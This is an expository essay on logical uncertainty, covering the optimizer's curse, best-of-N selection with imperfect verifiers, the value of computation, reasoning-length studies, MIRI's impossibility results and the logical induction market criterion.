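When some estimates are more reliable than others, the correction can also change the choice. A reader of the LessWrong post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gave the example of ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The labels on the other nine can be off by up to 19 in either direction, and the highest is 60. All nine contain 45 coins, so anyone who trusts the highest label gets five fewer coins than the accurately labeled box holds.

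The curse doesn't depend on the normal distribution or on independent errors. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let V be a plan's estimate and μ its true value, let i be the plan with the highest estimate, and let b be the plan that is really best. Then

V_i − μ_i ≥ V_i − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b.

The first inequality holds because no plan is truly worth more than b, and the second because no plan has a higher estimate than i. If the estimates are right on average, the last term averages zero, so the first term must average zero or more.

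The size of the bias depends on how much the options differ. With three equally good options, Ben-Haim's notes give an average disappointment of 0.85 times the standard deviation of the errors. If neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation, the average falls to 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 for this case because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

### Correlated errors and errors of unknown size

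The next table shows what happens to the ten plans if the program always halves its estimates but is wrong about its errors. All figures are averages.

| Errors | Winner's estimate | Winner's true value | Half the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, standard deviation 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Same size, half the variance shared by all plans | 1.88 | 1.26 | 0.94 |
| Same size, fully shared | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
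| Independent, standard deviation 2 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 1.72 |

Plans share an error if, for example, they all rely on the same unfinished calculation. A shared error raises or lowers every estimate together, so it doesn't make any one plan more likely to be chosen, and halving then cuts too much. In the last row the errors are twice as large as the program assumes, so halving cuts too little.

The program can't find the right correction from its estimates alone. In the last row, the estimates have a standard deviation of about 2.24. They would have the same spread if the true values had a standard deviation of 2 and the errors a standard deviation of 1, but the winner would then be worth 2.75 instead of 0.69. To tell these cases apart, the program needs other evidence about its errors, such as a few plans whose value it has computed in full. Several readers of the LessWrong post raised a similar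 objection, asking where the prior for the true values would come from.

### Picking the best of many answers

Developers use the same kind of selection to get better answers from language models. In best-of-N sampling, a model answers a question N times and a verifier picks the answer it rates highest. The verifier may be a set of tests or a reward model, which is trained to score answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a verifier that ranks every answer correctly is always best for this purpose. But most verifiers make mistakes, and a larger N gives them more chances to pick a wrong answer.

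*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) used school arithmetic problems to measure the loss from neglecting logical uncertainty. A model with about a billion parameters answered 20.9% of the problems correctly on a single attempt. The paper then compared ways of choosing among 32 answers the model produced for each problem.

| Method of choosing | Correct |
|---|---|
| Perfect verifier | 77.2% |
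| Verifier with 10% of its verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
| Most common answer | 45.5% |
| Verifier with 30% of its verdicts reversed | 28.7% |
| Verifier with 50% of its verdicts reversed | 21.1% |

A verifier with a 10% error rate does so much harm because wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones on hard problems. If only one of 32 answers is right, it approves an average of 0.9 right answers and 3.1 wrong ones. A verifier that checked only the format of an answer did no better than one with half its verdicts reversed.

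Choosing the most common answer requires no verifier but fails when the model often makes the same mistake. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) analysed 256 attempts at each problem in a set. At least one attempt was right for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only 45%. The attempts were so alike that 256 were equivalent to about 13 independent ones.

Checking each answer several times doesn't necessarily help either. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an example, calculated from assumed error rates, in which 40% of a model's answers are right. The verifier always accepts 90% of the right answers and always rejects the other 10%. A single check accepts wrong answers 47% of the time on average, but 60% of the wrong answers are each more likely than not to be accepted, so a majority vote over many checks accepts them. Repeated checking therefore lowers accuracy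 among accepted answers from 56.1% to 50.0%. If the verifier instead has a 60% chance of accepting each right answer on any one check, repeated checking raises accuracy from 46.0% to 52.6%.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out what happens as the number of samples N grows if each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error. If the errors are normally distributed, an extreme score is still good evidence of quality, so more samples keep helping. If very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality, and the chosen answer ends up no better than a random one.

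They then tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the highest-scoring eighth of the answers was no worse than average. The six exceptions all involved writing code. One reward model did best with two samples, and by 32 its accuracy had fallen by 5.9 percentage points. With three others, any selection made the answers worse, by up to 17.1 points. So the failure does occur, but it is uncommon, at least with up to 32 samples.

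Selection also inflates measured progress when a system tries to improve itself. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had small Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 other questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. The larger set gave a more accurate score through more computation, so part of the original uncertainty was logical.

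GEPA, a standard tool for improving prompts, had the same problem. With 16 questions, it reported an average gain of 38.8 points on one task when the real gain was 19.2. These experiments establish the effect in open models and public tools, but they do not measure how much it harms users of the leading commercial systems.

### The value of further thought

In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating a computation as an action with costs and benefits of its own. The value of computation is the expected improvement in a decision from thinking further, minus the cost of the thinking. For a computation c,

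VOC(c) = E[max_a U(a | c)] − max_a U(a) − cost(c).

U(a) is the expected utility of action a given what the system has worked out so far, U(a | c) is its expected utility once c has finished, and E averages over the possible results of c.

Suppose a program can run a large job by either of two methods. Method A takes 10 hours. Method B's running time follows from its code, but the program hasn't worked it out. It assigns a 40% probability to 4 hours and a 60% probability to 16 hours. B's expected running time is therefore 11.2 hours, so without further computation the program should use A.

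An hour of analysis would settle how long B takes. There is a 40% chance that B takes 4 hours, which would save 6 hours compared with A. Otherwise the program would use A as planned. The expected saving is 2.4 hours, or 1.4 after subtracting the hour of analysis, so the program should do the analysis. A three-hour analysis would not be worthwhile. Nor would any analysis if B took either 11 or 16 hours, because the program would choose A in both cases. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of a chapter of Russell and Wefald's book, lists both reasons not to compute: the time spent outweighs the benefit, or the result can't change the decision.

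Now suppose the program stores only its estimate of 11.2 hours for B and treats it as exact. No analysis can then change its judgment that B is slower than A, so the formula gives every one-hour analysis a value of −1. The program will never analyze further, even when that would save hours. Its designer can add a fixed rule, such as AlphaZero's rule of searching until the time for a move runs out, but a program following such a rule may spend as long on an obvious move as on a difficult one.

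### Reasoning about reasoning

Calculating the value of a computation is itself a computation. To decide whether the one-hour analysis was worthwhile, the program needed the 40% and the 4 hours, and finding good values for those also takes time. It could first calculate whether that time would be well spent, but the same question would then arise about the new calculation, so a program that followed the method literally would never reach a decision.

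In practice, designers stop after one level and use an approximation that takes little compute, commonly valuing each computation as if it were the last. This can fail when two computations are useful only together. Suppose a program must choose between A, which takes 6 hours, and B, which has two stages, each equally likely to take 2 or 8 hours. The program can check how long each stage takes. Learning that one stage takes 2 hours still leaves B with an average of 7, so neither check can change the decision on its own. Together, they have a 25% chance of revealing that B takes 4 hours. If each check takes six minutes, doing both saves a net 18 minutes on average, but a program that values them separately will do neither.

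Reasoning about how to reason is called metareasoning. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) studies how a system should divide its resources between metareasoning and the problem itself. Another approach is to do most of the metareasoning in advance. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) trained a program to estimate the value of computations, and its decisions about when to stop computing were close to optimal. In a simulated emergency, it was still useful after they counted the time it spent on metareasoning. If the training problems resemble the later ones, this approach ends the regress for the running system by moving the part that needs the most computation to training.

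### Thinking too long and too briefly

Reasoning models often use the wrong amount of computation for a problem. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model from Alibaba, to add 2 and 3. It wrote 13 solutions in 901 tokens, about 20 times as many tokens as ordinary chat models used. They then trained the model to give shorter correct answers, which cut its output on a set of 500 competition problems by 48.6% without reducing accuracy.

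Models can also give up on a promising idea too soon. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that on hard competition problems, wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones and switched between approaches far more often. More than 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one sound approach that the model had abandoned. Harder problems produce both longer and worse answers, so the difference in length doesn't prove that switching caused the errors. The paper's second experiment gives better evidence, because accuracy rose when the researchers made the model less likely to write words that introduce a new approach.

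*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, reported a third pattern. As puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi got harder, models at first reasoned for longer. Past a certain difficulty they reasoned less, although they had plenty of tokens left, and almost always failed. Critics replied that some of the puzzles had no solution and that others required very long lists of moves. Stopping early can also be reasonable, because more computation has little value when a problem is trivial or when further thought has almost no chance of solving it. A sensible system would spend most of its time on problems in between.

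Several methods now adjust the amount of reasoning to the problem. *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to choose whether to reason before answering. On three sets of mathematics problems, its responses became 53% shorter on average and its accuracy rose by 2.4%. Capping the number of samples can also help. Gui and colleagues used half of their data to choose a cap for each combination of task and reward model, and the other half to test it. Compared with always taking 32 samples, this raised accuracy by 9.2 points in the six combinations where high scores had been misleading, but by less than one point across all 65.

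A deployed product also provides some evidence. When OpenAI released the programming model GPT-5-Codex in September 2025, it compared the model with GPT-5 on requests from its own employees. The new model used 93.7% fewer tokens than GPT-5 on the 10% of requests that needed the fewest, and worked about twice as long on the 10% that needed the most. So GPT-5 had divided its effort very differently, though OpenAI didn't report how accuracy changed on the same requests.

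### Can training remove both faults?

An engineer could accept all these findings and still see no need for a theory of logical uncertainty. She could argue that models think too long because their developers rewarded correct answers and did not penalize extra tokens. The results from QwQ, AdaptThink and GPT-5-Codex support this argument. In each case, developers used training to change how a model divided its effort, without giving it an explicit formula for the value of computation.

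She also has a good reply about the optimizer's curse. Suppose a neural network is trained on the raw estimates and true values of thousands of past plans to minimise its squared error. If the plans are like the ten above, it will learn to halve each estimate without being given Bayes' rule. Plans that it values at 1.09 will then be worth 1.09 on average, so choosing the highest no longer produces a bias. The faults of best-of-N selection also don't carry over directly to training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training tolerates mistaken rewards, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can be worse for training than a less accurate one.

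The right formula can also fail to help when its assumptions don't hold. Hu and Tang derived a rule for accepting a new instruction only if its corrected gain was positive, and set the rule's parameters from a pilot run. The rule improved isolated decisions, but over whole runs with 16 questions it ended 2.1 points below simply keeping whichever instruction scored better, a difference that could be due to chance. Their formula assumed fresh questions for each decision, but the program reused the same ones, so errors from earlier choices affected later comparisons. A less demanding precaution worked better for measuring progress. Scoring the first and the current instruction on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

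Both the trained network and the 64 questions depend on known answers, which developers don't have for open conjectures or untried research plans. If they train the system on solved problems instead, they have to guess how large its errors will be on the unsolved ones. In the table of ten plans, a wrong guess of that kind led the program to assign an expected value of 1.72 to a plan worth 0.69.

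## What should a theory of logical uncertainty achieve, and what is impossible?

A system working on an unsolved problem cannot check its confidence against a known answer. A theory of logical uncertainty could give it another basis for that confidence, but researchers have no agreed test for whether a proposed theory is right. Instead, they have listed properties that good reasoning about unproved claims should have and tried to find out which of these a single method can have together.

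### Seventeen requirements

Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen of these properties from the literature. They fall roughly into seven families.

| Family | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | A program can produce the probabilities and keep refining them | The method can't depend on knowing which programs run forever |
| Consistency | The probabilities become coherent in the limit and come close to coherence before then | "This program prints 0" and "this program prints 1" get probabilities that add up to at most 1, even before anyone runs the program |
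| Learning | The reasoner uses the patterns and evidence it has | An untested 100-digit number has about a 1 in 230 chance of being prime |
| No unfounded certainty | Only a proof or disproof justifies a probability of 1 or 0 | The Riemann hypothesis stays below 1 however many cases support it |
| Self-knowledge | The reasoner knows its own probabilities and expects its later ones to be more accurate | A reasoner that gives a conjecture 70% is nearly sure that it does so |
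| Efficiency | The method runs fast enough to use | Predicting a program's output takes less time than running the program |
| Usefulness for decisions | The reasoner concentrates on claims that affect its choice | To choose between two sorting programs, it works out only which is faster on the data at hand |

Resistance to Dutch books belongs with consistency, provided that it is required only against bookies with realistic computing power. The last family also includes sensible answers to counterpossible questions, which ask what would follow if something logically impossible were true.

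*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives 1/ln N as a reasonable first guess for the probability that a large number N is prime. Someone who then learns that N is odd should double that probability.

In a comment on Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield gave an example from mathematics. Experts had no consensus on the Poincaré conjecture until William Thurston made it part of a broader conjecture about three-dimensional spaces. Evidence for the broader conjecture then convinced them of the narrower one, even though that evidence had no direct bearing on the narrower one. Coherence requires this, although the mathematician John Morgan called it paradoxical. The broader conjecture implies the narrower one, so anyone who gives the broader one a probability of 80% must give the narrower one at least 80%.

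Corfield also gave a numerical example of the problem of old evidence, which Garber had traced to logical omniscience. A student is 50% sure of a formula she has worked out for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off. A friend tells her that setting the height to zero gives the correct area of a flat ring. She already knew the area of a ring, but not that her formula would produce it. A correct formula is certain to pass this test. If she had assigned a 10% probability to her formula being wrong and still passing, her confidence should rise to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%.

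As in Garber's scheme, the statement "my formula gives the right answer for a ring" has its own probability. The 50% and the 10% are guesses, and a theory of logical uncertainty would have to explain what makes such guesses reasonable.

### Deleting contradictory assignments

In one standard proposal, a reasoner starts by giving the same probability to every truth assignment, which is a combination of truth values that a set of claims could have. When the reasoner proves that an assignment is contradictory, it deletes that assignment and scales up the probabilities of the others so that they again add up to 1.

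Suppose that A and B are two claims with no known connection, and the reasoner then proves that A implies B.

| A | B | Before the proof | After the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| True | False | 1/4 | 0 |
| False | True | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| False | False | 1/4 | 1/3 |

P(A) falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and P(B) rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The model can represent a reasoner who is not logically omniscient, because a contradictory assignment keeps its share of the probability until the reasoner finds the contradiction.

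The direction of the change is often sensible. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* gives the example of the Banach–Tarski paradox, a theorem that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. The theorem depends on the axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory, so learning about the theorem may make someone less confident in the axiom.

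But the post also shows that someone who chooses which implications to prove can push a probability almost anywhere. Suppose she picks ten true multiplications that the reasoner has not checked. In logic, any claim implies every true claim, so she can prove that A implies each of the ten, whatever A is about. Of the remaining truth assignments, 1,024 make A false and only one makes A true, because an assignment that makes A true must also make all ten multiplications true. P(A) falls from 1/2 to 1/1,025, although the reasoner has learned nothing about A.

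She can then pick twenty false multiplications and prove that each implies A, which raises P(A) to 99.9%. If the reasoner checks all thirty, P(A) returns to 1/2, but she can always find more such multiplications, so the probability may never settle. According to a later post, *An Untrollable Mathematician*, Sam Eisenstat found a prior and a way of updating it that prevent this manipulation and converge to coherent probabilities.

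### Why no program can be coherent about arithmetic

In 1964 Haim Gaifman formalised the state that a reasoner would reach if it could go on deleting assignments forever. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, give two conditions for coherence with a set of axioms:

- if the axioms prove φ, then P(φ) = 1;
- if the axioms prove that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

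Gaifman showed that every coherent probability assignment is a weighted mixture of truth assignments that cover the whole language and contain no contradictions. If the axioms are strong enough for arithmetic, they prove the output of any program that halts, because one can write out every step of the run as a proof. A coherent reasoner is therefore certain of every such output and can be uncertain only about sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

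No program can compute probabilities of this kind. If one could, we could write a second program, D, that uses it to compute the probability of "D outputs 1". (A standard technique lets a program refer to its own code.) D outputs 0 if the probability is above 50%, and 1 otherwise. Because D halts, the axioms prove what it outputs, so the probability should be 1 if D outputs 1 and 0 if D outputs 0. Both cases contradict the rule D uses to choose its output, so the first program can't exist.

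A program can still approach coherence by printing a converging series of estimates for each sentence, with limits that together form a coherent assignment. This is enough to meet the requirements of computability and consistency in the limit.

### Gaifman's requirement

Gaifman also proposed a condition on universal claims, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. As a reasoner sees more and more cases of a true universal claim, its confidence should approach certainty. In symbols,

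P(for every x, φ(x)) = lim P(φ(0) & φ(1) & … & φ(n)) as n grows without limit.

This demand conflicts with the other requirements, though it looks modest for anyone who learns from examples. To see why, suppose that a computable method converges to coherent probabilities and becomes certain of every true universal claim whose cases a computer can check one by one. Let R be a program that, given an input k, goes through the method's estimates for the claim "R halts on every input", starting with the k-th, and halts as soon as it finds one below 1%.

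R halts on every input. If it ran forever on some input k, "R is still running after n steps" would be true for every n, and a computer could check each case. The method would become certain that R never halts on k, so its estimates for "R halts on every input" would approach 0. But then R would find an estimate below 1% and halt on k, which is a contradiction.

So however late R starts searching, it finds an estimate below 1%. The estimates converge, so their limit is at most 1%, even though the claim is true. Gaifman's full condition requires a probability of 1 for this claim, because the axioms prove that R halts on each particular input. No computable approximation to a coherent assignment can satisfy that condition.

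Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved a general result of this kind at a MIRI workshop in July 2013. In the abstract that MIRI released the next year, they assumed only that a method has some plausible coherence properties and becomes certain of true universal claims in the limit. If such a method is computable, it must give arbitrarily low probabilities to some short true claims of the form "for every x there is a y". The claim about R has this form, since for every input there is a step at which R halts. So does the twin prime conjecture, though the theorem doesn't imply that any method would go wrong on that conjecture.

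"Short" matters here because of the requirement to avoid unfounded certainty. Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, a note from another MIRI workshop, proposed that any sentence of length ℓ should have a probability of at least 2^(−ℓ) unless coherence forces it to be 0. Changing R's threshold from 1% to 1/10^1,000,000 adds only a few symbols to R, but the new threshold is far below the proposed minimum even for a sentence a million symbols long.

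Researchers who want a computable method have therefore mostly given up Gaifman's requirement. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, state that the probability their method gives to any claim its axioms can't prove settles below 1. If a program never halts but the axioms can't prove it, the reasoner can watch the program run indefinitely without approaching certainty that it never halts. This seems an acceptable loss, because no reasoner ever sees every case, and one that settles at 99% can still act on the claim. Giving up computability instead would mean that the method couldn't be built.

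### Proposals up to 2014

Gaifman's 1964 paper described what a reasoner's beliefs should eventually be, but not what they should be after a minute or a year of thought. Hacking's 1967 proposal addressed people who haven't finished thinking, but gave them little help in choosing a probability.

Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) defined specific probabilities. As Hahn describes it, the process works as follows:

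1. Draw a sentence at random, with each extra symbol of length halving its chance.
2. Add the sentence to a list, unless it contradicts the sentences already there or follows from them.
3. Repeat without end.

The probability of a sentence is the chance that this process makes it true. These probabilities are coherent, and a program can approximate them. Every sentence consistent with the axioms gets a probability above 0, because it has some chance of being drawn first.

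Paul Christiano noticed that Demski's process learns badly from statistics. Suppose the reasoner learns that exactly 90% of 10^100 otherwise unrelated claims are true. It should then give each claim a probability of 90%. But the process tends to reach claims with short descriptions first, and it decides each by what amounts to a fair coin flip. After about 2 × 10^99 flips, half the claims it has decided are false. These make up the full 10% that can be false, so the process has to make the remaining 8 × 10^99 claims true. A claim with a short description therefore gets a probability of about 50% just because its description is short.

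A method can also converge to the right answer in the limit even if its earlier estimates are useless. For example, it can assign a probability of 3% to a true claim about a program's output until it has run the program, then switch to 100%. *Inductive Coherence* makes this objection to Demski's approach, and the objection applies to any theory that only constrains the limit.

In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues wanted to keep Gaifman's requirement so that a reasoner could confirm universal hypotheses from examples. They also wanted to avoid giving probability 0 to anything possible, because under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability of 0. They showed that Gaifman's requirement is inconsistent with the strongest version of this second demand, which gives a positive probability to every sentence that doesn't contradict the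 axioms.

A program that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic illustrates the conflict. If the axioms are consistent, the program never finds one, but by Gödel's theorem the axioms can't prove this. The statement "the program finds a contradiction" is therefore consistent with the axioms and should have a positive probability. But for each n, the axioms prove that the program finds nothing in its first n steps, so Gaifman's requirement gives that statement probability zero. Hutter and colleagues weakened the second demand and proved that probabilities meeting all their criteria exist. But Garrabrant and colleagues noted that, by a result of Sawin and Demski, these probabilities have no computable approximation.

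Christiano's 2014 proposal, like Hacking's, required P(A) ≤ P(B) only once the reasoner had proved that A implies B, so it too left open what to believe before the proof. Hahn's note describes related work by Christiano and others from the previous December. Their reasoner keeps a finite list of sentences and respects only the logical relations it can prove using sentences on the list. The list resembles Garber's short list, but the reasoner can extend it over time. To choose among the probabilities that remain possible, Christiano suggested maximising a quantity similar to entropy, which favours spreading probability evenly. Hahn wrote that none of the workshop's ideas was polished enough to be a complete proposal.

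### Two half-solutions

In 2015 and 2016, MIRI researchers and their collaborators divided the problem in two. A good reasoner should notice logical relations between claims before it can prove them, and notice how often similar claims turn out true. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* announced a method for each.

*Inductive Coherence* deals with logical relations. Let M_n(φ) be the reasoner's probability for φ at stage n of its thinking, and suppose that some program can quickly list triples of sentences φ_n, ψ_n and χ_n, where "quickly" means in time polynomial in n. If the axioms prove, for each triple, that exactly one of its three sentences is true, the main condition requires that

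M_n(φ_n) + M_n(ψ_n) + M_n(χ_n) → 1 as n grows.

The sentences change at every stage, so the reasoner can't wait for a proof about any one triple. If the proofs get longer too fast for it to catch up, it can meet the condition only by learning the pattern. Two further conditions require the probability of a contradiction to approach 0 and the probabilities to converge along any quickly listed sequence in which each sentence implies the next. Together, these conditions guarantee coherence in the limit.

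A modification of Demski's method meets them. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of posts, had introduced this modification. It draws random programs instead of random sentences, treats everything a program prints as a set of claims, and accepts the whole set unless it finds a contradiction with what it has already accepted. If a short program prints an endless list of theorems, the method will almost certainly draw that program eventually. It then accepts the later theorems long before it could prove them. The method requires an enormous amount of computation. At stage 20, it runs more than a million programs for more than a million steps each, and checks for contradictions using every proof up to a million symbols long.

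This method is not known to handle frequencies. *Inductive Coherence* gives the example of a distant digit of pi, where there is no reason to expect the method to reach a probability of 10% for a particular value. If a program outputs "this digit is not a 7" for every digit of pi, it is right nine times out of ten, but the method rejects all of the program's claims once it finds a contradiction and has no way to give partial credit. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* also sketches an argument, with an admitted gap, that the method lacks the good properties of Solomonoff induction when it has to learn about the world.

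*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) is about frequencies. It uses a fast-growing sequence of powers of 3. The first is 3³ = 27 and the second is 3^27, about 7.6 trillion. The third is a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below, and nobody is ever likely to know its first digit.

Benford's law provably holds for the powers of 3 as a whole, so the share that begin with a 1 is log₁₀ 2, or about 30.1%. A method passes the Benford test if its probability for "the n-th number in the sequence begins with a 1" approaches 30.1% as n grows. That probability is right only if no quick calculation can do better, for instance by picking out a subset in which half the numbers begin with a 1. That no such calculation exists is an unproved assumption.

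A programmer could pass the test by writing 30.1% into the code. The generalised test therefore requires the right frequency for every sequence of sentences that no quick calculation can distinguish from flips of a biased coin. To find it, their algorithm considers many candidate probabilities P for a sentence. It compares each P with the record in classes of sentences that include this one, using pairs of short programs X and Y that each define a class. The mismatch is

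B = max(K(X), |F − P| × √Q / (K(Y) × √(log log Q))),

where Q is the number of sentences in both classes that the algorithm has managed to decide, F is the share of those that are true, and K is a program's length in bits. For each P, the algorithm looks for the Y that makes the mismatch as large as possible when X is then chosen to make it as small as possible. It outputs the P with the lowest result.

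Suppose that both classes contain claims that some digit of pi is a 7, and that 10% of 10,000 decided claims are true. For P = 50%, the term |F − P| × √Q is 40, and with a million decided claims it would be 400. For P = 10%, it is 0. The mismatch for a wrong probability therefore grows as more claims are decided. Dividing by K(Y) stops the algorithm from giving much weight to contrived classes.

The algorithm runs within a fixed time limit for each sentence and passes the generalised test. But it looks up a separate record for each sentence and never compares the probabilities of related sentences. It was unclear whether its estimates converge for a claim that the axioms neither prove nor refute. A 2016 successor treated the problem as learning to predict large computations from the results of small ones, but gave only very weak bounds on how long the learning would take.

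A practical reasoner needs both to learn from observed frequencies and to respect logical relations between claims. In MIRI's example, an agent must choose between quicksort and mergesort for a particular dataset. If quicksort has been faster on 80% of similar datasets, a frequency method would suggest a probability of 80% for "quicksort is faster here". The probability of "mergesort is faster here" can then be at most 20%, because the two claims can't both be true. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* listed as an open question whether any single method could both meet the conditions of inductive coherence and pass the generalised Benford test. MIRI reported that the method for each problem didn't seem to help with the other. Later in 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues obtained both abilities from one new condition, that no efficiently computable betting strategy can exploit the reasoner's probabilities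 without limit.

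## How does logical induction assign probabilities to unproved claims?

Logical induction treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in an imaginary market. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner must buy and sell shares at its own prices. Garrabrant and colleagues relaxed the older ban on Dutch books, which only a logically omniscient reasoner can satisfy. Their reasoner may lose some bets to an opponent who knows more logic, as long as no efficient program can win an unlimited amount from it. They call a sequence of prices that meets this standard a logical inductor, and gave an algorithm that produces one.

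### The parts of the market

The market runs in numbered days, each a stage of thinking that can take any length of time. Each day, a program called the deductive process adds proved sentences to a list. On day n, for example, the list might hold every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. A theorem whose shortest proof has a billion characters would appear on day one billion, and until then the reasoner has to assign it a probability without a proof.

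Each day, the reasoner assigns every sentence a probability between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to filling in a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. In their algorithm, each column has only finitely many nonzero entries, so the reasoner can write out each day's probabilities in full.

A trader is a program that takes the day number n as input and outputs a trading strategy. It must run in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. The strategy is a formula that calculates how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell from the prices up to and including that day's. The formula must be continuous, so that a tiny change in a price never causes a jump in the amount traded.

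Nobody can be sure what a share in an unproved sentence is worth, so the definition covers every possibility that the list has not yet excluded. A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything on that day's list true and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. The claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7 is true in some plausible worlds and false in others until the list settles it, even though arithmetic allows only one answer.

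### The criterion

Let T_i(φ) be the number of shares in φ that a trader buys on day i, with sales counted as negative, and let P_i(φ) be the price. By day n, the trader's net gain in a world W is

Σ_{i ≤ n} Σ_φ T_i(φ) × (W(φ) − P_i(φ)),

where W(φ) is 1 if φ is true in W and 0 if it is false. Suppose that someone works this out for every day and for every world that is plausible on that day. The trader exploits the market if the results have a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, it risks a fixed sum and its possible gains grow without end. The logical induction criterion says that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market.

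A reasoner can meet this criterion and still lose money. Suppose it charges 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if a digit of pi has a given value, and it offers this bet for every possible value of every digit. A bookie with a table of the first million digits can make $900,000. The criterion permits this because the bookie's total winnings are limited.

The criterion also covers bets that never pay out. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but can't prove either sentence alone. A trader buys 10 shares in φ at 20 cents each and 10 in ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the prices stayed the same, the trader could repeat this every day and exploit the market without learning which sentence is true.

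### Two traders

The simplest trader looks for a claim and its negation whose prices don't sum to $1. Suppose a claim costs $0.60 and its negation costs $0.55. A trader who sells one share in each receives $1.15. Exactly one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the trader owes $1 and keeps $0.15. The trade requires no proof and doesn't depend on what the claim is about. If the prices stay there, the trader can repeat it every day at no risk, so a logical inductor must eventually correct them.

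When the prices of a claim and its negation add up to less than a dollar, the trader buys both instead. According to *Market Logic I*, an earlier draft of the theory had a special rule that let traders exchange equal holdings of the two for cash. With prices of 50 and 45 cents, a trader could buy a fifth of a share in each for 19 cents and exchange them for 20. The published version reaches the same result by letting traders bet on every combination of sentences. *Market Logic I* adds that prices come to follow ordinary probability theory only because the market is built on ordinary logic, in which every claim is either true or false.

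Other traders profit only on average. Suppose that each day the reasoner prices a share in "this digit of pi is a 7" at $0.30, using a different digit each time. About a tenth of these digits should be 7s, so a trader who sells one share a day receives $0.30 and owes $0.10 on average, a gain of $0.20. The digits have to be very far out, because a program can compute the nth digit of pi in polynomial time and a trader could otherwise work out the answer. Garrabrant and colleagues used the digit at position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could write out Ack(4, 4) in full.

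However, a trader who sells every day doesn't exploit the market, because the trader opens bets faster than the deductive process settles them. With 1,000 bets open, there is a plausible world in which all 1,000 digits are 7s and the trader has lost $700. The possible loss grows with the number of open bets, but the definition of exploitation requires a fixed limit on losses.

The trader must therefore wait for earlier bets to settle, and never have more than one share at risk. Checking whether a bet has settled can take longer than polynomial time, so the trader in the published proof runs the check for only n steps on day n. It treats the bet as open until some check finishes, which means it may wait longer than necessary. Its gains grow very slowly but without limit. If 10% is the true frequency and no efficient rule predicts the digits better, a logical inductor can't keep the price at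 $0.30.

### Finding prices that a trader cannot beat

The algorithm has to set prices that no such trader can exploit. One of its three components, MarketMaker, sets the prices. Given a single strategy for the day, MarketMaker searches for prices at which that strategy gains almost nothing in any world. It can do this because it receives the strategy before it sets the prices.

The search is for a fixed point, meaning a set of prices that the following adjustment leaves unchanged. For each sentence, take the price p, add the number of shares that the strategy would buy at the current prices, and cut the result off at 0 and 1:

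new price = max(0, min(1, p + shares bought)).

If the price doesn't change, the strategy either trades nothing, buys at a price of 1, or sells at a price of 0. Buying at 1 can't make a profit because a share pays at most a dollar, and selling at 0 can't because the seller receives nothing. The table shows three strategies for a single sentence.

| Shares bought at price p | Fixed price | Trade at that price |
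|---|---|---|
| 0.10 − p | 0.10 | None |
| Always 1 | 1 | Buys one share for $1 |
| (0.10 − p) + 2 × (0.40 − p) | 0.30 | None overall |

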